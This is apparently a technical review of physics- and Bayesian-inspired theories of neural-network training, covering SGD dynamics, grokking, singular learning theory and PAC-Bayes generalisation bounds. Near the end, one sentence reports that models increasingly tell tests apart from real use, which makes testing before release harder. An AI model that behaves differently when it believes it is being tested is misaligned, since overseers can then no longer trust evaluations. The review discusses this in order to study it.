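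| Least control (Meulemans and colleagues) | Yes, by design | Excess loss once the control force is zero, if the loss is convex in the output | Proof; accuracy close to backpropagation's |
| Neuronal least action (Senn and colleagues) | No; the known voltage equation guided it | Other learning rules in the cortex | Nobody has observed the proposed rule |
| Cognitive action (Betti and Gori) | Yes, by design | Little until someone specifies the potential | No experiments |
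| SGD as approximate inference (Mandt and colleagues) | Yes, from noise and curvature | Any other spread around a minimum | Yes, in regression |
| Implicit potential (Chaudhari and Soatto) | No | A potential that changes with the learning rate; the fall in free energy forbids nothing | The noise, yes; the potential, no |
| Thermodynamic free energy (Sadrtdinov and colleagues) | The energy, yes; the temperature, no | A temperature that falls as the learning rate rises | Yes; it rose |
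| Singular learning theory, Bayesian learners | Yes | A switch between solutions at a different sample size | Yes, in a toy network |
| Singular learning theory, SGD | The formula, yes; its link to SGD, no | Changes in the data that shift the learned rule the wrong way | Yes; both shifts went the right way, one by an unexpected mechanism |
| Control as inference, KL-penalised training | Yes, by the reward and penalty | Any other optimum | Proof; real training may stop short |
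| Free energy principle (Friston and colleagues) | No | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Active inference agents | Yes, once a designer sets the model and preferences | Equal success without information terms when rewards are hard to find | Yes; the terms helped in three of four control problems |
| Potential for language-model agents (Song and colleagues) | No; they fitted it to the jumps | Log ratios that do not cancel around loops | Partly, on sparse data |

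A failure in the last column is evidence that the account made a testable prediction. For example, Tanaka and Kunin's Lagrangian could be wrong about large learning rates because the optimiser's settings fixed all its terms, so none could be adjusted to fit the results.

A "no" in the second column does not rule out a principle either. Lagrange's mechanics also reproduced laws that Newton had already found. Its Lagrangians make predictions because their constants carry over from one experiment to another. For example, an object's mass, measured on a scale, also determines how fast it bounces on a spring. Guo and Schölkopf's Lagrangian could gain support in the same way if it gave the best update rule for a kind of model on which nobody had yet tuned an optimiser.

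## Whether gradient training settles where free energy says it should

A Bayesian posterior is a distribution over all possible settings of a network's weights, whereas a training run starts from one setting and visits a tiny fraction of the others. Free energy can describe where the run ends only if the run's random steps favour the same weights as the posterior and the run lasts long enough for that bias to take effect.

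Langevin dynamics satisfies the first condition, because its long-run distribution is the Gibbs distribution. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) studies it mainly for that reason. Langevin dynamics is the continuous-time limit of algorithms that deliberately add Gaussian noise, such as the sampler that estimates the LLC, but the paper notes that it is not the limit of SGD. Because the noise in SGD is uneven, Huang and Deng consider training in general to be poorly described by simple thermal relaxation, in which a system settles towards equilibrium at a fixed temperature.

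### A solvable network that collapses

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) shows how far SGD can depart from the posterior. The argument uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, in which doubling one weight and halving another leaves the output unchanged. The attention layers of transformers also have this symmetry.

The smallest case is a network with two weights, $u$ and $w$, and output $uwx$. Let $g$ be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product $uw$. By the chain rule, one step of SGD gives

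$$u'=u-\eta g\,w,\qquad w'=w-\eta g\,u$$

Squaring both and subtracting makes the cross terms cancel:

$$u'^2-w'^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-w^2)$$

Small steps therefore shrink the difference between the squared weights, whatever the sign of $g$. For example, let $u=2$, $w=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$. A batch with $g=0.5$ moves the weights to 1.975 and 0.4, and one with $g=-0.5$ moves them to 2.025 and 0.6. The two batches push the product in opposite directions, but both reduce the difference of squares from 3.75 to 3.741.

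Gradient flow conserves this difference exactly, and isotropic noise spreads it out. Under SGD with batch size $b$, in the continuous-time approximation,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left|u^2-w^2\right|=-\frac{\eta}{b}\,C_0\left|u^2-w^2\right|,$$

where $C_0$ is the variance of the derivative between examples. If the examples disagree even at the best weights, $C_0$ stays positive and the difference decays to zero. The weights end up on the lines $u=w$ and $u=-w$, and they fluctuate along these lines but not across them.

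SGD's distribution lies on a line, which has no area, so a posterior with an ordinary density gives that line zero probability. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite in both directions. Variational free energy, which SGD supposedly minimises, equals surprise plus one of these divergences, so it is also infinite, the worst possible value.

An infinite divergence is weak evidence of a mismatch. Any distribution confined to a set of zero volume has one, including a single trained network, and adding a little Gaussian noise to the weights would make it finite. After the collapse, the network can also still represent any product $uw$. The distribution of that product is stronger evidence, because the product determines what the network computes.

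Ziyin and colleagues solve for this distribution and find a threshold in $\eta/b$ above which both weights go to zero and the network learns nothing. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the correct output is $x$ plus noise of variance 1, the threshold is 1/3 by their formula, or 1/4 after a correction for finite steps. As $\eta/b$ rises towards the threshold, the fluctuations of the weights shrink to zero, whereas raising the temperature of a Gibbs distribution normally spreads it out. At small learning rates the most likely product is close to the best fit, and Ziyin and colleagues accept SGD as a good Bayesian sampler only in that limit.

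The collapse can also take longer than a training run. The difference of squares shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about $b/(\eta^2C_0)$ steps. In the same example $C_0$ is 4 at the best fit, so with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$ this takes 2,500 steps at batch size $b = 1$ and 250,000 at $b = 100$. In an overparameterised network, where the temperature falls to zero as the network fits every example, the difference can stop shrinking before the weights balance.

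Ziyin and colleagues prove the infinite divergence only for a minimal linear model. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons on synthetic data. The gradient noise in its two layers balanced, but the sizes of the layers balanced only approximately. In such networks the balance condition depends on other weights that keep fluctuating, so the weights are not guaranteed to collapse exactly onto a thin set.

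The model's final distribution also depends on the initial weights. If all the weights start at zero, they stay there. When the output is a sum of several products $u_iw_i$, the products that remain nonzero keep fixed ratios to one another. Even an unlimited run therefore does not visit all equally good solutions in the proportions that the posterior gives them, which physicists call broken ergodicity.

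### Barriers without hills

Even with ideal noise, a run may never leave the region where it first fits the data. Under the Arrhenius law from chemistry, the typical time to cross a barrier is proportional to $e^{B/T}$, where $B$ is the barrier's height and $T$ is the temperature. With $B=0.5$ and $T=0.1$, the exponential is about 148, and halving the temperature raises it to about 22,000. The crossing time depends on the barrier's height, not just on how much lower the free energy is on the other side.

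A barrier between minima can form where the valley connecting them narrows, even if the loss barely rises. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and connected the resulting minima by curved paths of low loss, which ordinary training rarely explores. The loss stayed nearly flat along these paths, but the curvature in other directions rose towards the middle, making the valley narrower there.

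They explain the effect with a valley $\tfrac12g(y)\,x^2$, where $y$ is the position along the valley and $g(y)$ the curvature across it. Thermal noise gives $x$ a variance of $T/g(y)$. Averaging the downhill force along $y$ over these fluctuations leaves

$$-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\cdot\frac{T}{g(y)}=-\frac T2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log g(y),$$

which pushes towards the wider part of the valley. (The paper's own formula leaves out the factor of ½.) This is the same entropy term that favoured the wide valley over the sharp one in the earlier example.

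To observe the force, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, projecting each step back onto the path. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. They returned faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if the force is proportional to temperature. Without the projection, SGD left the path in other directions, so the experiment shows that the force exists but not that it alone confines an ordinary run. Here, free energy helps explain why a run stays near one minimum even if another has lower free energy.

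The clearest cases of delay come from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* gives evidence that barriers cause the delay. In its experiments on linear networks, weight decay created low-accuracy states that trapped the networks until SGD noise carried them over the barrier. The escape times followed the Arrhenius law and varied by a factor of about a hundred.

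*How to explain grokking* (2024) instead proposes that grokking is a random walk among weights with zero loss, from narrow ravines to a wide valley. A random walk takes about the square of the number of steps in a direct path. If memorising takes 1,000 steps and the distances are similar, grokking should take about a million, which roughly matches simulations.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares memorisation to rapidly cooling a liquid into a glass, which then relaxes slowly. Its measurements on transformers trained on arithmetic showed no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising. Yet *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) notes that training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, spends a long time among low-entropy solutions that generalise badly. A run can therefore be far from equilibrium even when there is no barrier. The linear networks show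 that barriers can cause a long delay, but they don't show that barriers cause every case of grokking.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, compared a trained network with one drawn from equilibrium. Both were small transformers that learned addition modulo 67, in which sums wrap around after 66. Their weight vectors had the same length, and both answered every test question correctly. AdamW took 120 passes through the data, while the equilibrium sampler, which searches for the solutions that occupy the most volume at a given training loss, ran for 120 million passes.

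The two networks had very different weights. A measure of how many independent directions a weight matrix uses was 2.2 for one attention matrix in the trained network and 96.8 for the same matrix in the equilibrium network. When both networks also had to memorise 500 random examples, accuracy on the original test questions fell to about 75% in the trained network and about 95% in the equilibrium network. The comparison used only one starting network of each kind, and the equilibrium network had a higher training loss (about 0.37, compared with 0.14). Still, it shows that perfect test accuracy is not evidence that training has reached equilibrium.

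### Predicting how long grokking takes

If free energy governs these transitions, it might also predict when they happen. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a version of the Arrhenius law in which the waiting time for a transition depends exponentially on the change in Bayesian free energy between the memorising and the generalising network. Lakkapragada calculated the free energies from the training loss and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC).

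Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums as training data, and analyzed only the 168 that grokked. Lakkapragada then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the waiting time against the change in free energy. The slope was negative, as Lakkapragada expected, but $R^2$ was low, so the free-energy change accounted for little of the variation in waiting times.

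Even the sign is hard to interpret. The paper defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one. The free energy is supposed to fall, which would make the change positive, but the paper says it is negative. A larger fall therefore went with either a longer wait or a shorter one, depending on which convention the plot follows. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok can also distort the slope, because some of them might have grokked later.

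The second test used 60 toy models of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied, which pass through several sudden changes in one run. Lakkapragada found a positive slope when smoothing the loss curve before looking for transitions, but a negative slope with a simpler method, and so called the test inconclusive. Neither experiment measured the barrier height that the Arrhenius law requires, and Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating it as future work. The weak results therefore count against using free-energy differences to predict when transitions happen, but they do not test the barrier theory.

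### When the posterior predicts what Adam learns

The most favourable evidence concerns which solution a network learns, not when it learns it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies copy heads, which are attention heads that look up the previous token and form the first half of an induction circuit. The network in the study has one attention layer and learns to output the previous token at each position.

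The paper calculates the posterior over attention patterns by averaging over the other weights. It calls the negative logarithm of this posterior an action, but the quantity is closer to a Bayesian free energy than to an action in mechanics, because it assigns a number to a pattern rather than to a path. Symmetry reduces each pattern to two numbers, which measure how evenly the head attends to the whole sequence and how strongly it attends to the previous token.

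In softmax attention, the usual type, the action has two competing minima, one where the head attends evenly to everything and one where it copies. For sequences of 25 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of five, copying becomes the lower minimum at about 300 training sequences, so the theory predicts a sudden jump. For linear attention, a simplified type, the theory predicts a gradual change from even attention towards copying.

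Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks with Adam at each of 14 dataset sizes. The results closely matched the predicted attention patterns, including the jump in softmax attention and the gradual change in linear attention. The theory also correctly predicted how the boundary moved when they changed the sequence length or the vocabulary. All the softmax networks reached the best minimum, but some of the linear ones got stuck at a higher loss and were removed before the comparison. This filtering is legitimate because it was based on loss rather than agreement with the theory, but it means the linear results describe successful runs rather than typical ones.

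The match is also weaker evidence for free energy than it appears. The theory uses a low-noise limit in which the terms that measure the volume of weights become negligible. The remaining terms make it equivalent to gradient flow with weight decay, so Adam only has to minimize the loss plus a penalty on large weights, without sampling the posterior.

Lavie and colleagues note that even this equivalence depends on the order of two limits, zero noise and infinite training time. If the noise vanishes first, a run can stay in a poor minimum forever, but at any positive noise level an infinitely long run escapes. Their Langevin sampler agreed with the theory, but they started it from weights that Adam had found, so the agreement is little evidence that a sampler would find the right minimum from a random start. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, none of the observed jumps made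 the change that the posterior favoured.

### Motion along a set of zero loss

The other favourable result is mathematical. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how isotropic noise moves the weights of a network that already fits its data perfectly. In the limit of small learning rates, the weights can move only along the set of zero loss, and the analysis indicates that they drift towards parts of that set with a lower LLC.

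The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ shows how this works. It is zero on both axes. On the axis where $w_1=0$, the loss rises quadratically to either side, so the LLC is ½, while on the axis where $w_2=0$ it rises as a fourth power and the LLC is ¼. Suppose the weights start on the first axis, at $w_2=1$. The valley there has curvature $2w_2^4$, so it widens towards the origin, and the entropic force that Di Carlo and colleagues describe pulls the weights that way. In Larsson's units the motion is approximately

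$$dw_2=-\frac{2}{w_2}\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion. The pull grows without limit near the origin, and the weights arrive there after an average time of ½. At a learning rate of 0.01, with noise of the corresponding strength, that is about 5,000 steps.

On the second axis, the pull towards the origin is only $1/(2w_1)$. That is too weak to hold the weights there, so they wander along this axis and never return to the first. This takes them from an LLC of ½ to one of ¼, as the Bayesian free energy would favour. But training, unlike the posterior, can reach only solutions connected to the starting point by a continuous path of zero loss.

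Larsson derives the candidate motion on each part of the set but does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to it, or that the separate pieces join into one process. The theory requires isotropic noise and an analytic loss, which excludes many ReLU networks. The noise requirement is the greater obstacle to applying the theory to SGD, whose own noise vanishes once a network fits every example perfectly. The drift then needs another source of noise, such as random errors in the labels or noise added to the weights.

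### Conditions for agreement

The free-energy description is therefore most reliable for algorithms that add isotropic noise, take small steps and run long enough to cross the barriers between solutions. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* cites bounds on how far such algorithms remain from the Gibbs distribution. These bounds assume inequalities whose constants can worsen exponentially as barriers rise relative to the temperature. The bounds can guarantee fast convergence when barriers are low, but when barriers are high, the convergence time they guarantee may be far longer than any practical run.

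Whether ordinary training agrees with the free energy depends on what the free energy is used to predict. Near a single minimum, SGD can reproduce the spread of the posterior if the noise acts in every direction and the learning rate is suitable. Rescaling symmetries break this match, and Ziyin and colleagues suggest removing them from the loss before using SGD for variational inference. The free energy can predict which solution a run will find under weaker conditions. With weight decay and little noise, the run only has to reach the best minimum, as all the softmax networks did. If several runs with the same data and settings finish at clearly different losses, as the linear-attention networks did, at least some have not reached that minimum, and the posterior alone cannot predict where the next run will stop.

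## Whether these accounts predict generalisation

Even a theory that predicted exactly where training stops might not predict how the network does on new examples. A network generalises if its error on new data from the same source stays close to its training error. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) starts from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals that separates training performance from generalisation. SGD brought deep networks to almost zero training error on the image sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their test error was still small. When the correct labels were replaced with random ones, SGD again reached almost zero training error, with only a modest increase in computing time.

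A network that memorises random labels for CIFAR-10 images learns nothing that generalises, so it gets about 90% of new images wrong, the same as guessing among ten classes. Gradient flow, Tanaka and Kunin's Lagrangian, and Pehle and Slotine's action describe its training as well as that of a network with correct labels, using the same equations of motion. The data enter these equations only through the training loss, which ends near zero in both cases. An account of generalisation therefore needs another quantity that differs between the two networks and can be computed without test data. Karkar and colleagues' transport cost is one candidate, and penalising it improved test accuracy mainly when training data were scarce. Most other candidates come from a free energy.

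### The learning coefficient and test error

Singular learning theory links test error directly to Bayesian free energy. Suppose a learner averages its predictions over the exact posterior, and let $G_n$ be the KL divergence from the true distribution of the data to those predictions after $n$ examples. Watanabe shows that the average of $G_n$ is the amount by which one more example raises the average free energy, minus a constant that depends only on the data source. The free energy contains the term $\lambda\log n$, where $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $\log(n+1)-\log n\approx1/n$, so

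$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]\approx K+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

The floor $K$ is the error of the best available weights. With an LLC of 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the excess over the floor is 0.02 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the LLC were half the number of weights, as in a regular model, a network with a million weights would have an excess of 10 nats, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives an error of only 2.3 nats. A low LLC could therefore explain why a large network does not overfit.

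However, the posterior can put more weight on the solution with the higher test error. In the earlier example with a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 50, the posterior switched to the complex solution at about 54,500 examples. If the formula holds for each region separately, the complex solution predicts better above 5,000 examples, because $50/5{,}000=0.01$. Between 5,000 and about 54,500 examples, the posterior therefore puts more weight on the worse predictor. Watanabe notes more generally that the region of lowest free energy need not be the region of lowest test error.

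The formula also changes with temperature. For a tempered posterior with inverse temperature $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]\approx K+\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu\right),$$

where the singular fluctuation $\nu$ measures how much the log probability of a training example varies across the posterior. At $\beta=1$ it cancels and only the LLC remains. The gap between test and training error is $2\nu/n$ at any temperature, so a statistician who can sample from the posterior can estimate the gap without knowing the LLC.

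These results describe averages over a posterior, while SGD produces a single network. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) narrows this gap with an upper bound on error that applies to any weights close enough to a global minimum, however training reached them. The bound is smaller near minima with a lower LLC, but a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a lower error.

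### Grokking as a choice between basins

Cullen and colleagues apply the theory to grokking. They propose that a network first reaches a memorising solution with a high LLC and later moves to a generalising one with a lower LLC. Their networks learn addition modulo a prime $p$ and have one hidden layer of $K$ neurons that square their input. For the generalising solution they derive

$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(3p-1)$$

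Each hidden neuron has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Changing them along one direction rescales the neuron without changing the output, and the other $3p-1$ directions each add ½.

The formula predicts that the final LLC grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons and almost in proportion to $p$, and the measured LLCs rose linearly with both. Cullen and colleagues also measured the LLC during training, in 100 runs with $p=53$ and 1,024 hidden neurons. The estimate uses only training data, yet it closely tracked the validation loss, rising to a peak and then falling as the network began to generalise. The total curvature of the loss behaved similarly at first, but after accuracy levelled off, the curvature rose again while the LLC kept falling.

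The formulas do not support the proposed order of the two solutions, so the evidence that the LLC falls comes only from the measurements. For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues give a range from $\tfrac12p(2p-1)$ to $\tfrac12pK$. In the network they followed, that is roughly 2,800 to 27,100, whereas the formula for the generalising solution gives about 80,900. These figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen and leaves out whatever they would add. The generalising formula may also give too high a value, since a trained network can have fewer distinct neurons than its width allows.

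Wider networks also ended with higher LLCs, although networks of every width generalised. On this task, therefore, the LLC cannot rank networks of different sizes by how well they generalise. The account also does not predict when grokking will happen, and attempts to predict waiting times from free energy have had little success.

### A guaranteed limit on test error

PAC-Bayes theory gives up exact prediction for a guarantee. It concerns a network whose weights come at random from a distribution $q$, which may depend on the training data, and it compares $q$ with a prior $p$ that may not. Let $\hat e$ be the average training error and $e$ the average error on new data. In the version that *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents, the following holds for every $q$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples:

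$$\hat e\log\frac{\hat e}{e}+(1-\hat e)\log\frac{1-\hat e}{1-e}\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one for each error rate. It is at least $2(e-\hat e)^2$, which gives a simpler but looser bound:

$$e\le\hat e+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 9.1 and the square root is $\sqrt{5{,}009/100{,}000}\approx0.22$. A training error of 3% then guarantees a test error of at most 25%. Solving the first inequality numerically lowers this bound to 17%. With zero training error, it lowers the bound from 22% to 9.5%. According to *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), the square-root form loosens the bound most when training error is close to zero, as it is for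 most neural networks after training.

The divergence from the prior is also the second term of the variational free energy. The link is closer in other versions of the theorem, which bound the test error through the sum $\beta n\hat e+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)$. This sum is a variational free energy with the number of training mistakes in place of the negative log likelihood.

The theorem also implies that the KL divergence must be large for a network that memorises random labels. If the training error is zero and the true error is 90%, the left side of the first inequality is $\log10\approx2.3$. Unless the training sample is unlucky, the divergence must then be at least about $2.3\times50{,}000$, or 115,000 nats, which is the information in the labels themselves. The divergence can be small for the network trained on correct labels, so it can distinguish the two networks in a way that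 the equations of motion do not.

Whether it is small in a trained network has to be measured. Dziugaite and Roy started from weights that SGD had found on a two-class version of the digit set MNIST, then searched for a broad distribution around them that minimised the bound. This limited the error to between 16% and 22% for networks with far more weights than training examples. Older bounds based on counting weights were vacuous for such networks because they allowed an error of 100%. But the error on held-out data was about 3%, so the new bound shows that the networks generalise but does not explain how well.

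### Guarantees for language models

Most bounds for large models use a code instead of a broad distribution. If the prior gives each possible network probability $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its description in bits, the divergence for a single network is at most $\ell \log 2$ plus a small overhead. A divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to about 7,200 bits, less than a kilobyte.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, keep the description short by describing only the change that fine-tuning makes. They adapted five safety classifiers, language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights that judge whether another model's answers are harmful. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe. Lamb and colleagues' own version can train as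 little as one number per layer. For a model with 32 layers, that add-on takes 80 bits to describe, with two bits for each number and 16 for a shared scale. On about 300,000 labelled examples from the BeaverTails dataset, this type of add-on had guaranteed error limits of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model, compared with 100% for standard LoRA.

Yet standard LoRA had the lower test error on BeaverTails, by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, so the bound ranks the two methods in the wrong order. This happens because it penalises a long description even when the extra bits do not increase the error. The guarantee also requires the original model to be independent of the examples, which it would not be if they had been part of its earlier training data.

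Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the method to a 4-billion-weight model that learns from automatic checks of its answers, such as unit tests for code. They first train a large add-on as a teacher and then distil it into a tiny one. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the tiny add-on's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's. The bound depends on the length of the final description and not on the search that led to it. This makes the method practical, but the result therefore doesn't explain why SGD found a solution that generalises.

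For models trained from scratch, the bounds apply to next-token loss. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) study models whose size and training data grow together in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. The number of weights per training token stays constant, but larger models' losses vary less and their weights can be rounded more coarsely, so the bound on the gap between training and test loss shrinks.

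Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, tighten these bounds by describing the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates possible training texts, a teacher trained on real data selects among them, and the code records only the selections. These take few bits to record when the two models make similar predictions. The code uses about one bit per weight, and the resulting bounds for billion-weight models are the tightest so far. They are tighter than bounds based on rounding weights to four bits, even assuming the rounding loses no accuracy. At equal loss, larger models had much shorter codes, which fits the idea that they learn simpler functions than their size suggests. Strictly, though, the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher.

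### Wide valleys

The best-known explanation of generalisation in this literature is that SGD's noise moves the weights into wide valleys, and that networks in wide valleys generalise. PAC-Bayes gives a reason why such networks would generalise. In a wide valley, $q$ can spread out without raising the training error, and a broad $q$ can be closer to a broad prior. If the noise is isotropic, the two-valley calculation implies that it moves the weights into wide valleys. Runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, and so the same temperature, should then end in equally wide valleys.

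*Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the early evidence. Keskar and colleagues observed that larger batches tended to give sharper minima and higher test errors, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found that sharpness was correlated with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. In a large-scale comparison of many measures in 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that those based on sharpness had the highest correlation with generalisation. Gradient noise could explain why batch size and learning rate affect sharpness, but a high learning rate also makes sharp valleys unstable, whatever the batch size.

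Dinh and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the width of a valley depends on how one writes down the network. In the earlier network with output $abx$, the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has a largest curvature of $a^2+b^2$ wherever $ab=1$. That is 2 at $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$, although the network computes the same function at both points. Rescaling the weights can therefore make the sharpness arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that this casts significant doubt on flatness alone as a predictor of generalisation.

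This objection applies less to the free energies, because a change of coordinates transforms the prior along with the valley and leaves their values unchanged. The LLC is ½ at both points. PAC-Bayes bounds also include the distance from the prior, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that rescaling the weights often lowers sharpness only by making them larger. For example, doubling the weights before a normalisation layer quarters the curvature but quadruples the weights' squared length.

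Recent tests do not settle whether flatter minima generalise better. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep the loss low throughout a small ball around its weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) notes that this has consistently improved generalisation across architectures and datasets. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenter changes the sharpness. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models could generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

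*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tested a measure that combines curvature with the noise in the gradients. In theory, such a measure gives the gap between training and test error for regular models. In four types of small network trained on a reduced MNIST, the measure's rank correlation with the gap ranged from −0.63 to 0.28. The correlation was high only when there were many weights per training example, near the regime where a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

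### Cold posteriors

If training generalises because it approximates a Bayesian posterior, that posterior should predict at least as well as any altered version of it. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes the finding that it often does not. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks often predict better at a temperature below one, which concentrates the posterior on its most probable weights. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where agents with colder posteriors scored higher across five temperatures and 50 runs on a set of small video games.

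With a correct model and exact inference, a temperature of one would be best, so when a lower temperature works better, many researchers suspect that the prior or the likelihood is wrong. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong model has this effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, that is, fits the training data too loosely. It also proves that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model, with another prior and likelihood. This keeps cold posteriors within the Bayesian framework, but if a researcher finds the best temperature by trying several on held-out data, the theory has not predicted it.

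Watanabe's formula explains why small models did not reveal that temperature can affect generalisation. In a regular model that contains the truth, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal half the number of weights, so the excess error is the same at every temperature. In a singular model they can differ, and $\nu$ changes with temperature, so whether cooling helps depends on the network and the data.

### Predicting how much data a network needs

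The most specific advance predictions come from Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, who ask how many examples a network needs before it can learn a given function. Suppose a network drawn at random from the prior has a probability of $e^{-E}$ of closely matching the target. For the posterior to favour such networks, the data must make up for that small probability. Each example contributes at most $k/(2\kappa)$ to the log odds, where $k$ is the average squared error of a random network and $\kappa$ sets how heavily the prior counts against the data. The number of examples must therefore be at least about

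$$n_*\approx\frac{2\kappa}{k}\,E$$

Computing $E$ exactly is too hard, so Rubin and colleagues estimate it for several ways in which the network could represent the target and choose the cheapest. In one case, a network with two hidden layers learns a cubic function of a single direction in $d$-dimensional inputs. If neither layer adapts to the task, $E$ grows as $d^3$. Alternatively, $M$ of the $N$ neurons in the second layer could specialise in the relevant direction. Each specialised neuron costs about $d$, but having more of them makes the target easier to express, so the total is roughly

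$$E\approx Md+\frac NM$$

$E$ is smallest at $M=\sqrt{N/d}$, where it is proportional to $\sqrt{Nd}$. Doubling both the width and the input dimension would require eight times as much data without specialisation but only twice as much with it.

Experiments agreed with the second figure. When Rubin and colleagues plotted the match to the target against $n/d$, the curves for different dimensions coincided. They correctly predicted that the amount of data an attention layer needs grows with the square root of the sequence length. They also correctly predicted that widening the first layer would eventually move the specialised neurons from the first layer to the second. Exact theories had not covered these architectures, so the results were not known in advance.

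The predictions cover how the amount of data needed scales, not the amount itself, and several steps in the derivation are heuristic. The networks were small and were trained with Langevin noise and weight decay, which brought them close to the posterior. Ordinary SGD may not do this. If the weight decay is negligible, a network can match the target only on the training examples, and the bound is no longer useful. The calculation also needs a formula for the target, which exists for a cubic function but not for ordinary text.

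## Whether these accounts predict safety-relevant behaviour

Theories of generalisation mostly concern new examples from the same source as the training data, but many safety questions, such as what an agent will pursue in an unfamiliar setting, concern other inputs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on such inputs, because training may have found a different algorithm in each. Testing can catch only some of these differences, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A theory that predicted behaviour from the training process would help to identify differences that testing misses. The best evidence that a free energy could make such predictions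 comes from reinforcement learning.

### A free energy for policies

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with the regret, $G(w)=R_{\max}-R(w)$, where $R(w)$ is the expected total reward of the policy with weights $w$ and $R_{\max}$ is the highest achievable. It also replaces training examples with episodes, which are runs of the task from start to finish. To turn regret into a probability, it uses a step from control as inference and gives the weights a likelihood of $e^{-nG}$ after $n$ episodes.

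Supervised learning has no counterpart to one complication. The episodes come from earlier versions of the agent, which behaved differently from the weights under evaluation. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each episode's shortfall $g_i$ by a factor $\rho_i$:

$$G_n(w)=\frac{\rho_1g_1+\rho_2g_2+\dots+\rho_ng_n}{n}$$

The shortfall is the best expected reward from the episode's starting state minus the reward the episode received. The factor is the episode's probability under the weights $w$ divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. An episode counts double if the policy with weights $w$ is twice as likely to produce it as the policy that did. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the factor depends only on how likely each policy is to choose the recorded actions.

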